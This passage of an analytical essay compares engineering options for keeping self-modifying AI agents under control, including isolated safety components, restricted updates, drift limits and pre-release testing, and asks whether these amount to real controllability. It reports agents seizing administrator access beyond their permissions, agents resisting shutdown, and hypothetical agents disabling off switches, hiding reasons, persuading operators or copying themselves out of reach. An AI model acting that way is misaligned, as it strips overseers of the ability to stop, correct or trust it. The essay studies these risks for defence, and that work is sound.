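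*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) connects the condition to controllability. It treats safety training, red-teaming and runtime guardrails as signals that correct a system, and argues that a finite amount of correction may stop generalising if self-edits expand capacity without limit. CodeBot could then fix every example its developer marked as wrong and keep the same fault everywhere else. The concern is reasonable, but limiting capacity would not by itself prevent a loss of control, because even a very simple program can fail to respond to its operator's commands.

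### Engineering options

Wang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the system cannot weaken the gate. They conclude that either the gate must stay fixed, something outside the system must enforce it, or every change to it must preserve the same limit on capacity.

A developer can apply this to other safety components by keeping the stop mechanism, the logs, the saved versions and the gate on machines the system cannot write to. It is then almost trivial to prove that these components survive an update, because no update can reach them, whatever the system learns. The proof fails if the system can break the isolation, and in the Hugging Face incident, agents gained administrator control of an internal OpenAI service. The developer also has to choose the right components to keep fixed, since SE-Agent lost many of its refusals even though its weights never changed.

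A restricted update language lists the changes a system may make and excludes all others. The chest scanner's adjustable threshold is a simple example, and the pre-determined changes in product law follow the same principle. A narrower list can permit larger steps. When Scrivens considered changes only to a controller's time constants, which set how quickly its artificial neurons respond, the permitted distance was 37 times larger than for changes to all its weights. Moser and colleagues consider the question of which restrictions restore which guarantees an open problem.

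A drift limit that triggers re-evaluation needs a valid sensitivity bound to guarantee safety between evaluations. Without one, the limit guarantees only that the system will be re-evaluated after a certain amount of measured change. The measure must also cover the part of the system that changed, since a limit on the weights, for example, would never have triggered for SE-Agent.

The developer can also refuse to run any new version until it has passed its tests. This avoids the uncertified period described in the section on monitoring, but it provides no more assurance than the tests do.

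| Option | What it guarantees | What the system gives up | Trials on large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed safety components | The components survive every update, if the isolation holds | Improving those components, and access to the machines that run them | Frozen weights are common in research agents, but they did not preserve refusals |
| Restricted update language | A property that somebody has proved for every permitted change | All unlisted changes, including useful ones | LoRA restricted which of Qwen's weights could change, without a safety proof |
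| Drift limit | Safety within the limit if the sensitivity bound is valid, otherwise only a re-evaluation | Large changes between evaluations | Scrivens tried it on Qwen2.5-7B with an estimated bound |
| Stop until approved | No untested version enters use | Immediate learning, or availability during tests | Cursor tests each new Composer version before release, mainly for performance |

A developer could combine these options by keeping the gate and the stop mechanism fixed, allowing changes only to memory and a small set of weights, and testing each new version before use. The guarantee for the fixed parts would then cover all later versions, but the developer would need to renew the evidence about everything else after each update.

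### Does the protected property amount to control?

All of these designs preserve a property that somebody has written down, which may not be the property that matters. Scrivens's gate protects a robot's distance from obstacles, and the capacity condition protects the ability to learn. A Gödel machine protects its expected reward, and might disable its off switch to do so. This mismatch may be hard to avoid, because the properties people can prove tend to be narrow, while "the operator is in control" is vague. Even if a stop button always worked, an agent could hide the reasons for pressing it, persuade the operator that nothing is wrong, or complete an irreversible action before the button is pressed.

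Defenders can reply that engineers can exactly specify some narrow properties that are worth guaranteeing. For example, a specification might require a supervisor program outside the agent's reach to end all the agent's processes and cancel its passwords within one second of an authenticated stop command. Engineers can verify this without defining good behaviour or understanding the agent's weights. The shutdown also does not depend on the agent's cooperation, which varied widely between models in the shutdown test.

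This reply works for part of controllability. Stopping, restricting and rolling back a system depend mostly on the software and machines around the model, so a developer can specify these functions and protect them from updates. But rollback cannot undo what the system did in the outside world, and stopping fails if the agent has copied itself to a machine the supervisor does not control. Inspection and correction are harder to guarantee because they depend on what the model has learned. A fixed logging program can record every action, but nobody has a specification that a gate could use to check whether the operator understands the new version or whether a correction will carry over to untested cases. Even with a proven stop mechanism, the operator needs evidence about the running version to decide when to use it.
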